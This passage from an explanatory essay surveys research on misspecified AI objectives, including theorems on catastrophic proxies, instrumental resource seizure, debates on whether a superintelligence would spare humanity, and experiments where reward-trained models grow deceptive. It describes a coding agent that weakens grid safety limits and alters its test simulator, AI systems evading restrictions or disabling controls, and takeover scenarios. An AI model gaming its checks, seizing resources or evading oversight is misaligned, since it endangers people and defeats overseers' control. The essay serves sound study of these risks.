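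Testers don't have to choose at random, though. Engineers who know that collisions are the danger can check the settings that cause them. In the four-setting junction, once they have corrected the value of the collision, any other error can at worst select the setting worth 0.4, which only delays a train. The theorem is more worrying when nobody knows beforehand what a disaster would look like.

Theorem 4.2 covers worlds where people do consider some states perfect. Suppose they valued the best railway setting at 1. If the proxy valued the collision at 1 too, the two would only tie. To rank the collision strictly highest, the proxy would also have to undervalue the perfect setting, so two of its four values would be wrong. More generally, if true utility takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other.

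This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic only if every optimiser that fits their definition ends up at the worst state. A proxy that gives a collision the same value as a perfect setting therefore doesn't count as catastrophic, although a system might choose either. The result also relies on the proxy having a maximum value of 1. If the proxy could assign the collision a value of 1.1, one error would again be enough to make it catastrophic, however many perfect settings there were.

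### A thin spike at the worst state

In a continuous world, such as one described by the positions of a fixed number of atoms, a proxy will have small errors almost everywhere. Cross and colleagues therefore allow it to differ from true utility by up to a tolerance, α. The designers guarantee that, for a state drawn from some probability distribution, the chance of a larger difference is less than β. Both the proxy and true utility must be continuous functions with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

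By Theorem 5.1, a catastrophic proxy can always meet this guarantee, however small α and β are. For example, suppose the state of the world is a number between 0 and 1, and true utility equals that number. The designers sample states evenly and require the proxy to be within 0.1 of true utility on more than 99% of them. A catastrophic proxy can pass this test as follows.

1. Start with true utility, but raise every value below 0.05 to 0.05 and lower every value above 0.95 to 0.95. No value changes by more than 0.05.
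2. Add a thin spike at the worst state, so that the proxy climbs from 0.05 at state 0.003 to 1 at state 0.
3. Add a thin downward spike around state 0.5, between 0.497 and 0.503, so that the proxy's lowest value is 0.

The proxy is now wrong by more than 0.1 on at most 0.9% of states, so it passes. But its highest value is at state 0, where true utility is 0, while the best state scores only 0.95. A thinner spike would still pass a stricter accuracy requirement.

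Checking the worst state directly helps only a little. If the designers tested state 0, they would rule out a spike there, but they could miss one at state 0.001, which is almost as bad. Cross and colleagues note that even when designers do all their testing at the worst state, some proxy can bring true utility arbitrarily close to the minimum.

### How likely is such an error?

Neither these results nor the theorem on tradeoff proxies shows that training is likely to produce a catastrophic proxy. Cross and colleagues describe the proxy with the spike as "not particularly natural". Estimating the danger would require knowing how probable different errors are.

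Suppose each value at the railway junction has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and that a wrong value is a random number between 0 and 1. With four settings, the system would choose the collision only about 0.1% of the time, because the collision's value would have to be wrong and would usually have to exceed 0.9.

Now suppose there are 20 switches and the best setting is still worth 0.9. About 10,500 values are wrong, and about 1,050 of those are above 0.9, so the highest score is almost certainly an error. Since the errors affect good and bad settings equally, if a third of all settings cause a collision, the system will choose one of them about a third of the time. The proxy is 99% accurate in both cases, but in the larger junction the optimiser has far more errors to choose from.

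Training doesn't produce errors at random in this way. Cross and colleagues cite evidence from Dingle and colleagues (2020) that machine learning tends to favour simple functions. An isolated spike makes a function more complicated, so training might rarely create one. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and Cross and colleagues point out that choosing a suitable language can make any given function as probable or improbable as one likes. A simple proxy can also be a bad one, such as a publication count, which is simpler than a measure that includes significance.

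Even a perfect objective wouldn't guarantee a perfect system. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, list three sources of error in training. First, a model of limited size can't represent every function. Second, its training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet, so a system that learns to recognise insects from photographs taken among leaves may fail when the background changes. Third, the training algorithm usually stops before it finds the best possible model.

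Maier and his co-authors conclude that developers can't tell in advance how much optimisation is safe given their system's errors. They also argue that severe failure is plausibly the default. The sources of error they list support the first claim better than the second, because being unable to rule out a catastrophic error doesn't make one probable.

### How much information would a safe proxy need?

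In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), who also studied the confusion of means with ends, look for a condition that every safe proxy has to meet. They ask how much information about people's wishes the designers would have to supply.

A *consequentialist* objective scores outcomes and ignores the actions that led to them. In the model, each outcome has a true utility between −1 and 1. The AI system understands its environment and chooses the plan with the highest expected score on its proxy.

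To define a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare two systems that know nothing about what people want. The first also knows nothing about its environment, like a robot controlled by an untrained neural network. It will probably just fall over, which is useless but leaves the world much as it was. The second understands its environment perfectly and skilfully pursues an arbitrary goal. It could rearrange the whole world to suit that goal, and the result would probably be worth close to 0.

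An average outcome below the *safety threshold* is catastrophic. The threshold can't be higher than the best average that uninformed behaviour achieves, or lower than a *baseline*. The baseline is the average true utility from optimising the best uninformed objective, plus half the standard deviation of that utility. If the threshold is at the top of this range, doing even slightly worse on average than the best uninformed behaviour counts as catastrophic, so some catastrophes are fairly mild failures.

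Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that manages the software for an electricity grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to write a change that the engineers would accept. But suppose it's extremely capable, and its proxy objective is to have few outages and pass simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to prevent the shutdowns and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Its score on the proxy improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The designers could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but there may be too many others to list in advance.

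The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which a system that understands its environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. Let *T* be the safety threshold, *b* the baseline and *p* the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Theorem 1 states that a safe proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about true utility:

(1/*p*) × [*T* log₂(*T*/*b*) + (1 − *T*) log₂((1 − *T*)/(1 − *b*))].

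With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the part in square brackets is about 2.33 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, a safe proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits.

As an analogy, suppose a diner has such severe allergies that only one dish in 100 is safe. The diner gives a friend written instructions for ordering, and wants at least an even chance of a safe meal. If the restaurant is known in advance, the instructions must carry at least 2.33 bits about which dishes are safe. If it could equally be any of a million restaurants, with no dishes in common, and knowing about one dish reveals nothing about another, the instructions must cover every menu, which takes at least 2.33 million bits.

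The next table shows how the minimum changes.

| Safety threshold | Baseline | Highest attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,330 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.33 million bits |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in a billion | 2.33 billion bits |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 3.98 million bits |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 0.21 million bits |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 6.50 million bits |

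Attainability affects the minimum most. Making every outcome a thousand times less attainable multiplies the minimum by 1,000, whereas making the baseline ten times smaller less than doubles it. At a threshold of 0.5, the diner still gets a dangerous meal half the time. Reducing that risk to 1% would take 6.50 million bits.

### Is that a lot of information?

The minimum of 2.33 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, roughly the plain text of a short novel. Developers train large language models on many terabytes of text, and one terabyte is 8 trillion bits. But the theorem's minimum covers only information about true utility, and most of that text may reveal little about what people want. A data set can therefore be far larger than the minimum and still not contain enough of this information.

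Human choices are a more direct source of information. Each choice of the better of two outcomes supplies at most one bit. A thousand people could supply 2.33 million bits by making 2,330 choices each, which is expensive but possible. If attainability were one in a billion, each person would have to make 2.33 million choices, which would take about 19 years of full-time work at one choice a minute.

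To conclude that a safe objective is out of reach, Marklund and colleagues have to assume much larger numbers than those in the worked case. For the coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes because any particular one will probably be unattainable. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

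The estimate of terabytes is also questionable, because describing an outcome completely can take far more information than picking out a safe one. If one outcome in 100 is safe, about 7 bits are enough to pick one out, however long its full description is. With a threshold of 0.5, the part of the formula in square brackets would reach a terabyte only if the baseline were about 1 in 2^(16 trillion). Safe outcomes might be that rare if every possible string of data counts as an outcome, since nearly all strings are noise. But a designer could exclude all the noise with one short rule, and the theorem assumes that no such rule exists.

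### Can one rule cover many outcomes?

Theorem 1 assumes that the true utilities of different outcomes are independent, so knowing the utility of one outcome doesn't help predict the others. This is why the diner needed separate instructions for every menu. If peanuts were the only problem, "nothing with peanuts" would cover a million menus.

Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation. In Theorem 2 they sort outcomes into groups whose members have the same true utility. The system knows the groups, but learning about one still reveals nothing about another. The formula stays the same, except that *p* is now the attainability of the most attainable group. If that were one in ten, the minimum in the worked case would fall from 2.33 million bits to about 23.

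They doubt that real groups would help this much, arguing that similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. If the environment has no randomness and the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, the group is no more attainable than its members, so the minimum doesn't fall.

That argument works poorly for details the system can't control. Suppose each outcome for the electricity grid includes a weather record, and a million records are equally likely. The system can't choose the weather, so no exact outcome has an attainability above one in a million. But people don't care which weather record an outcome includes, so all the outcomes in which the lights stay on belong to the same group. If the system can keep the lights on whatever the weather, that group has an attainability of 1, and the minimum falls to 2.33 bits.

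How much a real system could save depends on whether it groups outcomes as people would. The insect recogniser's rule worked on its training photographs but failed elsewhere. A powerful optimiser may look for outcomes unlike anything in its training data, where its rules are least reliable. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work.

The theorem also assumes that what people value is independent of what the system can attain. Restaurants break this assumption, because they choose dishes that their customers can eat. People have shaped much of their environment to suit themselves, so the outcomes within easy reach may be better than average. It's less clear that this would hold for a system that could rebuild the environment.

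A proxy can contain a lot of information about true utility and still lead to disaster. If a proxy reversed every preference, scoring the best outcome lowest and the worst highest, anyone who knew about the reversal could recover true utility exactly. The proxy would easily pass the minimum in Theorem 1, yet optimising it would lead to the worst attainable result. Designers therefore need to have enough information and use it correctly. The theorem applies only when they fix the proxy in advance and the system optimises it fully, so it doesn't rule out preventing catastrophe by correcting the proxy later or limiting what the system can do.

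### How much optimisation is dangerous?

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine the hypothesis that almost any goal someone specifies would cause human extinction if an AI system pursued it to the extreme. They call this the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law and take no position on whether it's true.

The hypothesis is "weak" because it concerns only extreme optimisation. Even if every wrong goal becomes dangerous at some level of optimisation pressure, that level could differ between goals, and for some goals it could be higher than any real system will reach. A much stronger claim would be that a single level is dangerous for every wrong goal.

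The spike example shows the difference. Cross and colleagues describe a *Boltzmann optimiser*, which multiplies each state's starting probability by *e*^(*kg*) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here *g* is the state's proxy value and *k* measures optimisation pressure. The table gives the expected true utility when every state starts equally likely, for the original spike, which is 0.003 wide, and for one a thousand times thinner.

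| Optimisation pressure, *k* | True utility with the original spike | True utility with the thinner spike |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.97 |
| 300 | less than 0.01 | 0.59 |
| 400 | less than 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both proxies are catastrophic in the long run, but at a pressure of 200 one has already destroyed most of the value while the other still works almost perfectly. Because a spike can be arbitrarily thin, no single level of pressure is dangerous for every proxy of this kind.

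However, extra accuracy delays catastrophe surprisingly little. The original spike holds half the probability when *k* is about 160. Making the spike a thousand times thinner raises that figure only to about 310, so doubling the optimisation pressure would cancel nearly all of the benefit.

Kovarik and colleagues distinguish the weak version from a quantitative one, which would estimate how much optimisation it takes to cause a disaster and how this depends on the goal. The quantitative version would be more useful to designers because it could show whether true utility falls slowly enough for them to notice and correct the proxy. In the spike example they might get very little warning, because true utility is still rising at a pressure of 50 and has fallen almost to zero by 300.

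### Can a simple model settle the question?

Kovarik and colleagues doubt that the models researchers can solve are suitable for testing even the weak version. They compare the problem to testing Bob's claim that a rocket pointed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still can't show whether he's right.

The argument they consider for extinction runs roughly as follows. People can't specify their values perfectly. A wrong goal gives a powerful system reasons to take apart its surroundings for resources, and people depend on those surroundings to survive. The system will probably be able to get around any restrictions that people place on it. To evaluate this argument, a model must meet several conditions:

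- It can't treat things like happiness or harm as basic parts of the world. A model that gives the system one button marked "help" and another marked "harm" leaves out the difficulty of specifying values.
- The system must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction. In the boat-racing game mentioned earlier, a crash could perhaps represent the captain's death, but not everyone's.
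- The system must have some way round its restrictions. It might persuade other agents to act for it, copy itself, disable the restrictions or use methods that its designers didn't foresee.

The modeller must also have tried to represent reality at least roughly. For a rigorous answer, experts would then have to find strategies for the system and prove that they are nearly optimal. This is possible for some kinds of poker. The real world meets all the other conditions, but nobody can solve it this way.

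Each condition seems to make a model more complicated, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect, but don't prove, that a model meeting all of them would be too complicated to solve. If they're right, the lack of a mathematical proof that AI could cause extinction is weak evidence that AI is safe. It isn't evidence of danger either, and the same difficulty would prevent anyone from proving the hypothesis false. Experiments aren't an easy alternative, because they may require building the kind of system whose safety is in doubt.

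The models discussed so far all fail some of these conditions. At the railway junction, the system can set switches but can't dismantle the track or persuade a signaller to help it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot works in a world where the things people value are just a list of numbers. Their theorems can't establish whether a misspecified AI system would cause extinction.

Kovarik and colleagues allow that researchers might split the question into smaller ones and study each with a manageable model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model could help with the question about resources, because it explains why an optimiser would use up whatever its proxy omits. Studying whether people could restrain such an optimiser would require a different model, because the robot in theirs never meets resistance.

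## Would plentiful resources remove the danger?

The physicist Frank Tipler suggested in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful AI systems will leave humanity alone. On this view, an optimiser that could draw on a whole solar system would have no reason to take the little that people need.

The university department example shows why plentiful resources don't remove the danger. Suppose the department's budget rises from 20 to 20 million and it still maximises its number of papers. Giving up the last unit of significance now adds only about 0.00000007 papers, but the department still gives it up. The proof that attributes omitted from the objective end at their floors holds for a budget of any size.

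That proof assumes that taking from an omitted attribute requires no effort. In practice, mining land or collecting energy takes effort, and an optimiser would leave a resource alone if the effort outweighed the gain. So whether plentiful resources remove the danger depends on how much a little more of a resource would add to the objective and how much effort it would take to get. The total amount matters only if it changes one of these.

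### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model an agent that can take resources from places it doesn't care about. Their universe consists of *n* regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions, keeping some idle if it likes. It then chooses an action for each region from those that the allocated resources make possible. Each action can change the region's state and return resources, and the agent's next pool is

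(resources left idle) ∪ (resources returned by each region).

The agent can always halt in a region, and halting uses no resources. Regions affect one another only through the shared pool of resources. The agent's utility is the sum *U*₁(*s*₁) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ), where *s*ᵢ is the final state of region *i*, and the agent picks a feasible strategy that maximises this sum. If *U*ᵢ is the same for every state of region *i*, the agent is *indifferent* to that region, which then resembles an attribute omitted from the objective.

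A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that returns everything the agent puts in and, at some point, yields something extra. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three results about it:

- **Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and some optimal strategy leaves enough resources idle for a cheap lunch there. Then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
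- **Theorem 2.** If those extra resources also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise achieve, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
- **Theorem 3.** This remains true if the agent cares slightly about the region, as long as the improvement elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

None of these conditions depends on the agent's total wealth. Suppose a region holds 10 units of energy and extracting them uses up 3. An agent that can use another 7 units will extract the energy, even if it already has a billion units. If extraction used up 12, even a much poorer agent would leave the energy alone. An agent will also spare a region if it has no use for anything more, or if it values the region's present state enough.

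Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. The formal definition is stricter, because it requires every action to return the resources it uses. Solar panels fit it only if building them and recovering the energy count as one action.

The theorems also show only that the agent takes resources, which it could do without ruining the region, for example by trading for them. But it trades only while trade yields more than force, and in the model it has no reason to care what state it leaves the region in.

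### How little the agent needs to gain

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a "Bit Universe". Each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X (disorder). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. It aims for as many 1s as possible, though it may value some regions more than others.

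Suppose people live in a region of four cells that the agent doesn't care about. A million other regions, which it values equally, each contain four 0s. Using only those regions, the agent would have to burn 2 million cells to turn the other 2 million into 1s. If it also burns the people's four cells, it can turn 2,000,002 cells into 1s. This improves the result by only one part in a million, but every optimal strategy burns all four of the people's cells.

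If all the other cells already contained 1s, the agent would gain nothing from the people's region. It might leave the region alone, but it would have no reason to do so.

An agent whose objective includes the people's region won't necessarily protect it either. If the agent gives any weight to 1s there, at most one cell in the region will end as a 0. The rest will be 1s or Xs, but the people wanted a mixture of 0s and 1s.

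Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is a perfect maximiser and that the model can't show when a more limited system would start behaving this way. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the general claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks it may have limited predictive value.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

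Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to the Sun in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any person. Yudkowsky imagines one building a Dyson shell, a structure that surrounds the Sun and collects its light. Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, so the system would lose almost none of the light by leaving a gap for Earth.

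Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that alone wouldn't give him a reason to hand it over. Similarly, a system that didn't care about people would do slightly worse by leaving the gap and gain nothing in return.

In the comments on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the version of the essay on the forum LessWrong, readers objected to the comparison. One pointed out that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity. Another thought people would be more like a founder whose company made $77 a year and who asks Arnault for a pension of that amount after he takes it over. Arnault might well agree out of sympathy or obligation, but Yudkowsky's argument concerns a system that feels neither.

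Trade would secure people's share of Earth's sunlight only if they could produce more from it, by the system's standards, than the system could produce itself. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, which economists call the *law of comparative advantage*. In Yudkowsky's example, trade cuts the labour that the more productive country needs from 26 hours to 25. But the law covers only the choice between trading and not trading. If that country could save two hours by seizing its neighbour's land, it would gain more that way than by trading.

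Yudkowsky doubts that a superintelligence would be content with a few gigawatts, partly because companies make more money from systems that work harder on difficult problems. He also argues that a system with a hundred different goals would want all of the Sun's energy if more energy would always help with even one of them. That goal would give the system a reason to take Earth's sunlight, but another goal could give it a stronger reason not to.

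### Could slight concern be enough?

Soares makes a similar argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he considers an AI system entirely indifferent to people. Such a system could take both the Sun's energy and the energy stored in Earth's plants and animals, provided that each source yielded more energy than it took to collect.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the important question is whether the system would be entirely indifferent to human survival. He guessed that killing everyone would increase its resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Most of that gain would come from expanding sooner, because keeping Earth habitable might delay the system by about a month. Even a very weak preference for keeping people alive could outweigh that gain. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly estimates that keeping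 people alive would reduce the resources AI systems could eventually reach by well under a billionth.

Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore agree that sparing people would take few resources. They disagree about how likely an AI system is to have enough concern for people to do so. In *Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, a podcast transcript, Yudkowsky accepts that a tiny amount of concern would be enough, but thinks creating it is as hard as making a system care completely. He compares this to writing an operating system that only occasionally behaves like Windows 11, which would still require writing all of Windows 11.

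Christiano's main evidence is that people care a little about weaker creatures, although they evolved without anyone designing them to be kind. In the exchanges collected in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, he estimates that humanity would spend more than a millionth of its resources on such creatures' preferences. He also argues that a mind with many different preferences has many chances to include a kind one. However, the evidence from humans covers only one species, and AI systems develop in a very different way.

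Even so, Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%. One reason is that resources can be scarce for each competitor even when they are plentiful overall. Suppose two AI systems each have an even chance of winning control of everything, and sparing people would lower one system's chance to 49%. By sparing them, that system would give up, on average, a hundredth of everything at stake. That is ten million times more than a billionth, so a very weak preference for sparing people wouldn't be enough.

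Soares says an AI might also kill people because they could build a rival superintelligence. Carl Shulman, who largely agrees with Christiano, replied that a powerful system could prevent this using few resources by assigning several AI guards to each person, though this reply is more convincing if the system has already won than if it is still fighting.

### How much does a tiny weight buy?

Whether slight concern saves anyone also depends on how the optimiser values each extra unit of resources. Let *s* be the share of the Sun's output that it leaves for people, and let *w* be the weight it gives them. If value is linear, its objective is

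*Û* = (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*) + *ws*.

Each unit of sunlight given to people adds *w* and loses 1 − *w*. If *w* is below one half, people get nothing, just as a good could end at zero on a straight budget. If value is logarithmic, the objective is

*Û* = (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *s*) + *w* ln *s*.

The optimiser does best when *w*/*s* = (1 − *w*)/(1 − *s*), which means that people's share, *s*, equals their weight, *w*. A weight of one in a billion therefore gets them a billionth of the Sun's output, about 2.2 times what Earth receives now.

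The table also includes two other cases. The first uses square roots instead of logarithms. In the second, the optimiser values everything else linearly, but it values people's sunlight at the full weight *w* if they have at least as much as Earth receives now, and at zero if they have less.

| Value of resources | Share for people when *w* is one in a billion | Weight needed to keep Earth's sunlight |
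|---|---|---|
| linear | 0 | about 1 in 2 |
| square root | 1 in a billion billion | about 1 in 47,000 |
| logarithmic | 1 in a billion | about 1 in 2.2 billion |
| all or nothing | Earth's present share | about 1 in 2.2 billion |

Diminishing returns don't always protect people. If returns grow with the square root of resources, people would get about 380 megawatts. Yudkowsky estimates that human bodies alone run on about 800 gigawatts, so this would sustain fewer than 4 million people, even if all of it could be turned into food.

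The answer is reassuring with a logarithm partly because a share of zero is then infinitely bad. An optimiser with this objective would never leave people with nothing, however small their weight. Nobody has shown that a real system would value resources this way.

The all-or-nothing case doesn't need that assumption. An optimiser could always gain from having more energy and still spare Earth, if it treated the survival of existing people as a single goal worth slightly more than the energy that Earth uses. Such an optimiser is probably closer to what Christiano has in mind than one designed to turn as much energy as possible into human welfare.

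Christiano measures kindness by the share of its resources that a mind would spend on helping weaker creatures, so a system that is "one in a trillion" kind by this definition spends a trillionth of its resources on them. But a system could slightly prefer to help people and still spend nothing on helping them. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay made a similar distinction between "caring a little" and "caring enough". For example, a system that would pay at most $1 to save someone would let that person die if saving them cost $2.

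### Would people like how their share is spent?

Even if a system spent a generous share of its resources on people, it might not spend them on anything people want. Soares gives the example of someone who could satisfy the preferences of every fish for $5, and might do it, but would rather spend the $5 on changing the fish so that they learned the meaning of friendship. A system that cared slightly about people might likewise prefer to turn them into something else. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that most slightly human-like preferences wouldn't give humanity even a slightly nice future.

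Oliver Habryka, who also debated Christiano, expects a system's kindness to change as the system becomes more powerful and thinks harder about its goals. It might stop favouring people who happen to exist already and use their share for beings it considers better. If it divided a billionth of the Sun's output equally among a thousand kinds of being, people would get a trillionth of the Sun's output, or about 1/450 of the sunlight Earth receives now.

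Slight preferences could also be hostile. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked why a system with a trace of human kindness wouldn't also have a trace of the human enjoyment of power over others. A system with both might keep people alive in conditions worse than death.

Christiano thinks his critics make helpful behaviour sound too hard. He argues that people who want to help another creature would normally ask what it wanted, and would drop a plan it objected to as strongly as being killed. He thinks a system can avoid killing everyone without having a perfect theory of human preferences. Soares was not convinced that such a system would do right by people, but the exchange moved him somewhat towards expecting it to keep them alive and alter them. He thought the chance of this was plausibly at least 1 in 1,000, but had not settled on a figure.

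## Has this been observed outside toy models?

Yes, but the cases don't all have the same cause. In some, pursuing the measured outcome takes shared resources away from the neglected one, as in the toy models. In others, the measure is faulty, like the publication database that counted papers twice. The two failures are easy to confuse because in both, a number improves while something people care about gets worse.

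Four questions about each case help to tell them apart: whether the neglected outcome drew on the same limited resources as whatever was counted in the proxy, whether anyone measured that outcome, whether it got worse as the proxy improved, and how much harm resulted.

### Traffic, epidemics and insulin

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty proxies for four computer simulations. The AI system in each simulation either controls self-driving cars among human drivers, sets COVID restrictions for a population modelled on Austin, Texas, gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or plays the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each system to maximise a proxy and then scored it on a "true reward", which stood for true utility. They varied the optimisation pressure mainly by changing the size of the system's neural network, with the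 largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalises acceleration too little | no | no |
| Traffic | penalises lane changes too little | yes | yes |
| Traffic | rewards average speed, not short commutes | yes | yes |
| Traffic | monitors speed only near the merge | yes | yes |
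| COVID | penalises harm to health too little | no | no |
| COVID | ignores political cost | yes | yes |
| Atari | gives smooth movement too little weight | no | no |
| Atari | penalises shooting | no | no |
| Insulin | counts health risk, not the cost of treatment | yes | no |

Four of the nine proxies are misweighted, and only one of the four did harm as the networks grew. A second did harm in a separate test, when Pan and colleagues trained the Atari system for longer. The true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell, which is overoptimisation. Wrong weights therefore did harm only in some cases, as the theory of tradeoff proxies would suggest.

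The shared budget is easiest to see in the traffic simulation, where cars compete for road space. With small networks, a self-driving car merged onto the highway and slowed the cars already there. When the proxy rewarded average speed, larger networks stopped the car before it could merge. Suppose there are 20 cars. If the last one merges, they all travel at 56 miles an hour. If it stops, its driver never gets to work, but the other 19 cars travel at 60 and the average rises to 57, counting the stopped car as 0.

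In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. In Neth's example, by contrast, the department moves gradually along the Pareto frontier, and anyone measuring significance could watch it decline. A larger network can find a plan that smaller ones never found, so tests on the smaller ones give little warning. A strong correlation between the proxy and the true reward gives little reassurance either, because in most of the simulations the two were still positively correlated across repeated runs, even when the optimiser was doing harm.

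Some of the harm doesn't look like a trade of true reward for proxy reward. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic system control its cars more precisely, the true reward fell but the proxy stayed about the same. Much the same happened when they gave the COVID system better data on infections. Some Atari systems also found a bug that froze the plane at the start of a level. This scored well on a proxy that rewarded staying alive without shooting, and it had nothing to do with scarce resources.

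The size of the harm also depends on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues put a hospital visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved, so the larger networks did worse on the true reward, which counted only money. A patient willing to pay more to avoid a medical emergency might still prefer the larger network's treatment.

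### Training a language model to be helpful

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) compares ways of training Mistral-7B, a small language model, to be both helpful and harmless. The paper describes these as common but often conflicting requirements. The table gives scores on one of the paper's two sets of test questions. The labels PPO-H and PPO-S appear to mean training for helpfulness alone and for safety alone.

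| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| PPO-H | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| PPO-S | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 80% |

If that reading of the labels is right, the first two training runs each used a subset proxy that left out a different aim. The researchers measured both aims in each run, and as the included aim rose, the omitted one fell far below where it started.

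It's less clear that helpfulness and harmlessness compete for a limited resource. An answer to a dangerous request can't both refuse and give full instructions, so the model has to sacrifice some of one or the other on those questions. But most questions may not force such a choice. The run labelled Fast RL improved both scores, so the starting model wasn't on the Pareto frontier. On the other set of questions, that run beat PPO-H on helpfulness, by 12.37 to 9.44, and on harmlessness, by 8.54 to −5.02. PPO-H's training didn't reward harmlessness, which fell further on those questions than its helpfulness required.

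### Competing for customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train language models to win over an audience. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. A model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, each chose their favourite. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version.

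After training, each model competed against its untrained version on new products, candidates and articles. A 50% win rate would mean training had made no difference. GPT-4o, a larger language model, checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Harm | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
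| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm usually rose with the win rate, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 posts in 1,024 before training to about 49 after. Llama's posts, however, became more popular and less misleading.

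The paper's summary makes the trade-off between sales and honesty look worse than the detailed results do. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different methods of training Llama. The method that increased sales by 6.3 percentage points raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%. That change is smaller than the typical variation between repeated checks of the same messages.

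El and Zou also repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience, whose members were described only by details such as age, education and income. Misrepresentation in sales pitches still increased by 18% on average, and populist language in campaign statements by 19%. But disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%.

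Real audiences create this pressure too. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained Llama and one by the untrained Llama. Participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. But they couldn't try the products. Customers who can return a misdescribed item, or warn others about it, would give a seller some reason to be accurate.

A shared budget does not explain these results well. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned, but making this false claim took no more resources than making a true one. Honesty and appeal can conflict here because of a different limit. A product has only so many real attractions, and once a pitch mentions them all, inventing another may be the only way to make it more appealing.

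That conflict doesn't explain every case. Under the simpler training method, the share of Qwen's pitches containing misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, even though its win rate rose by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### Performance targets and safety rules

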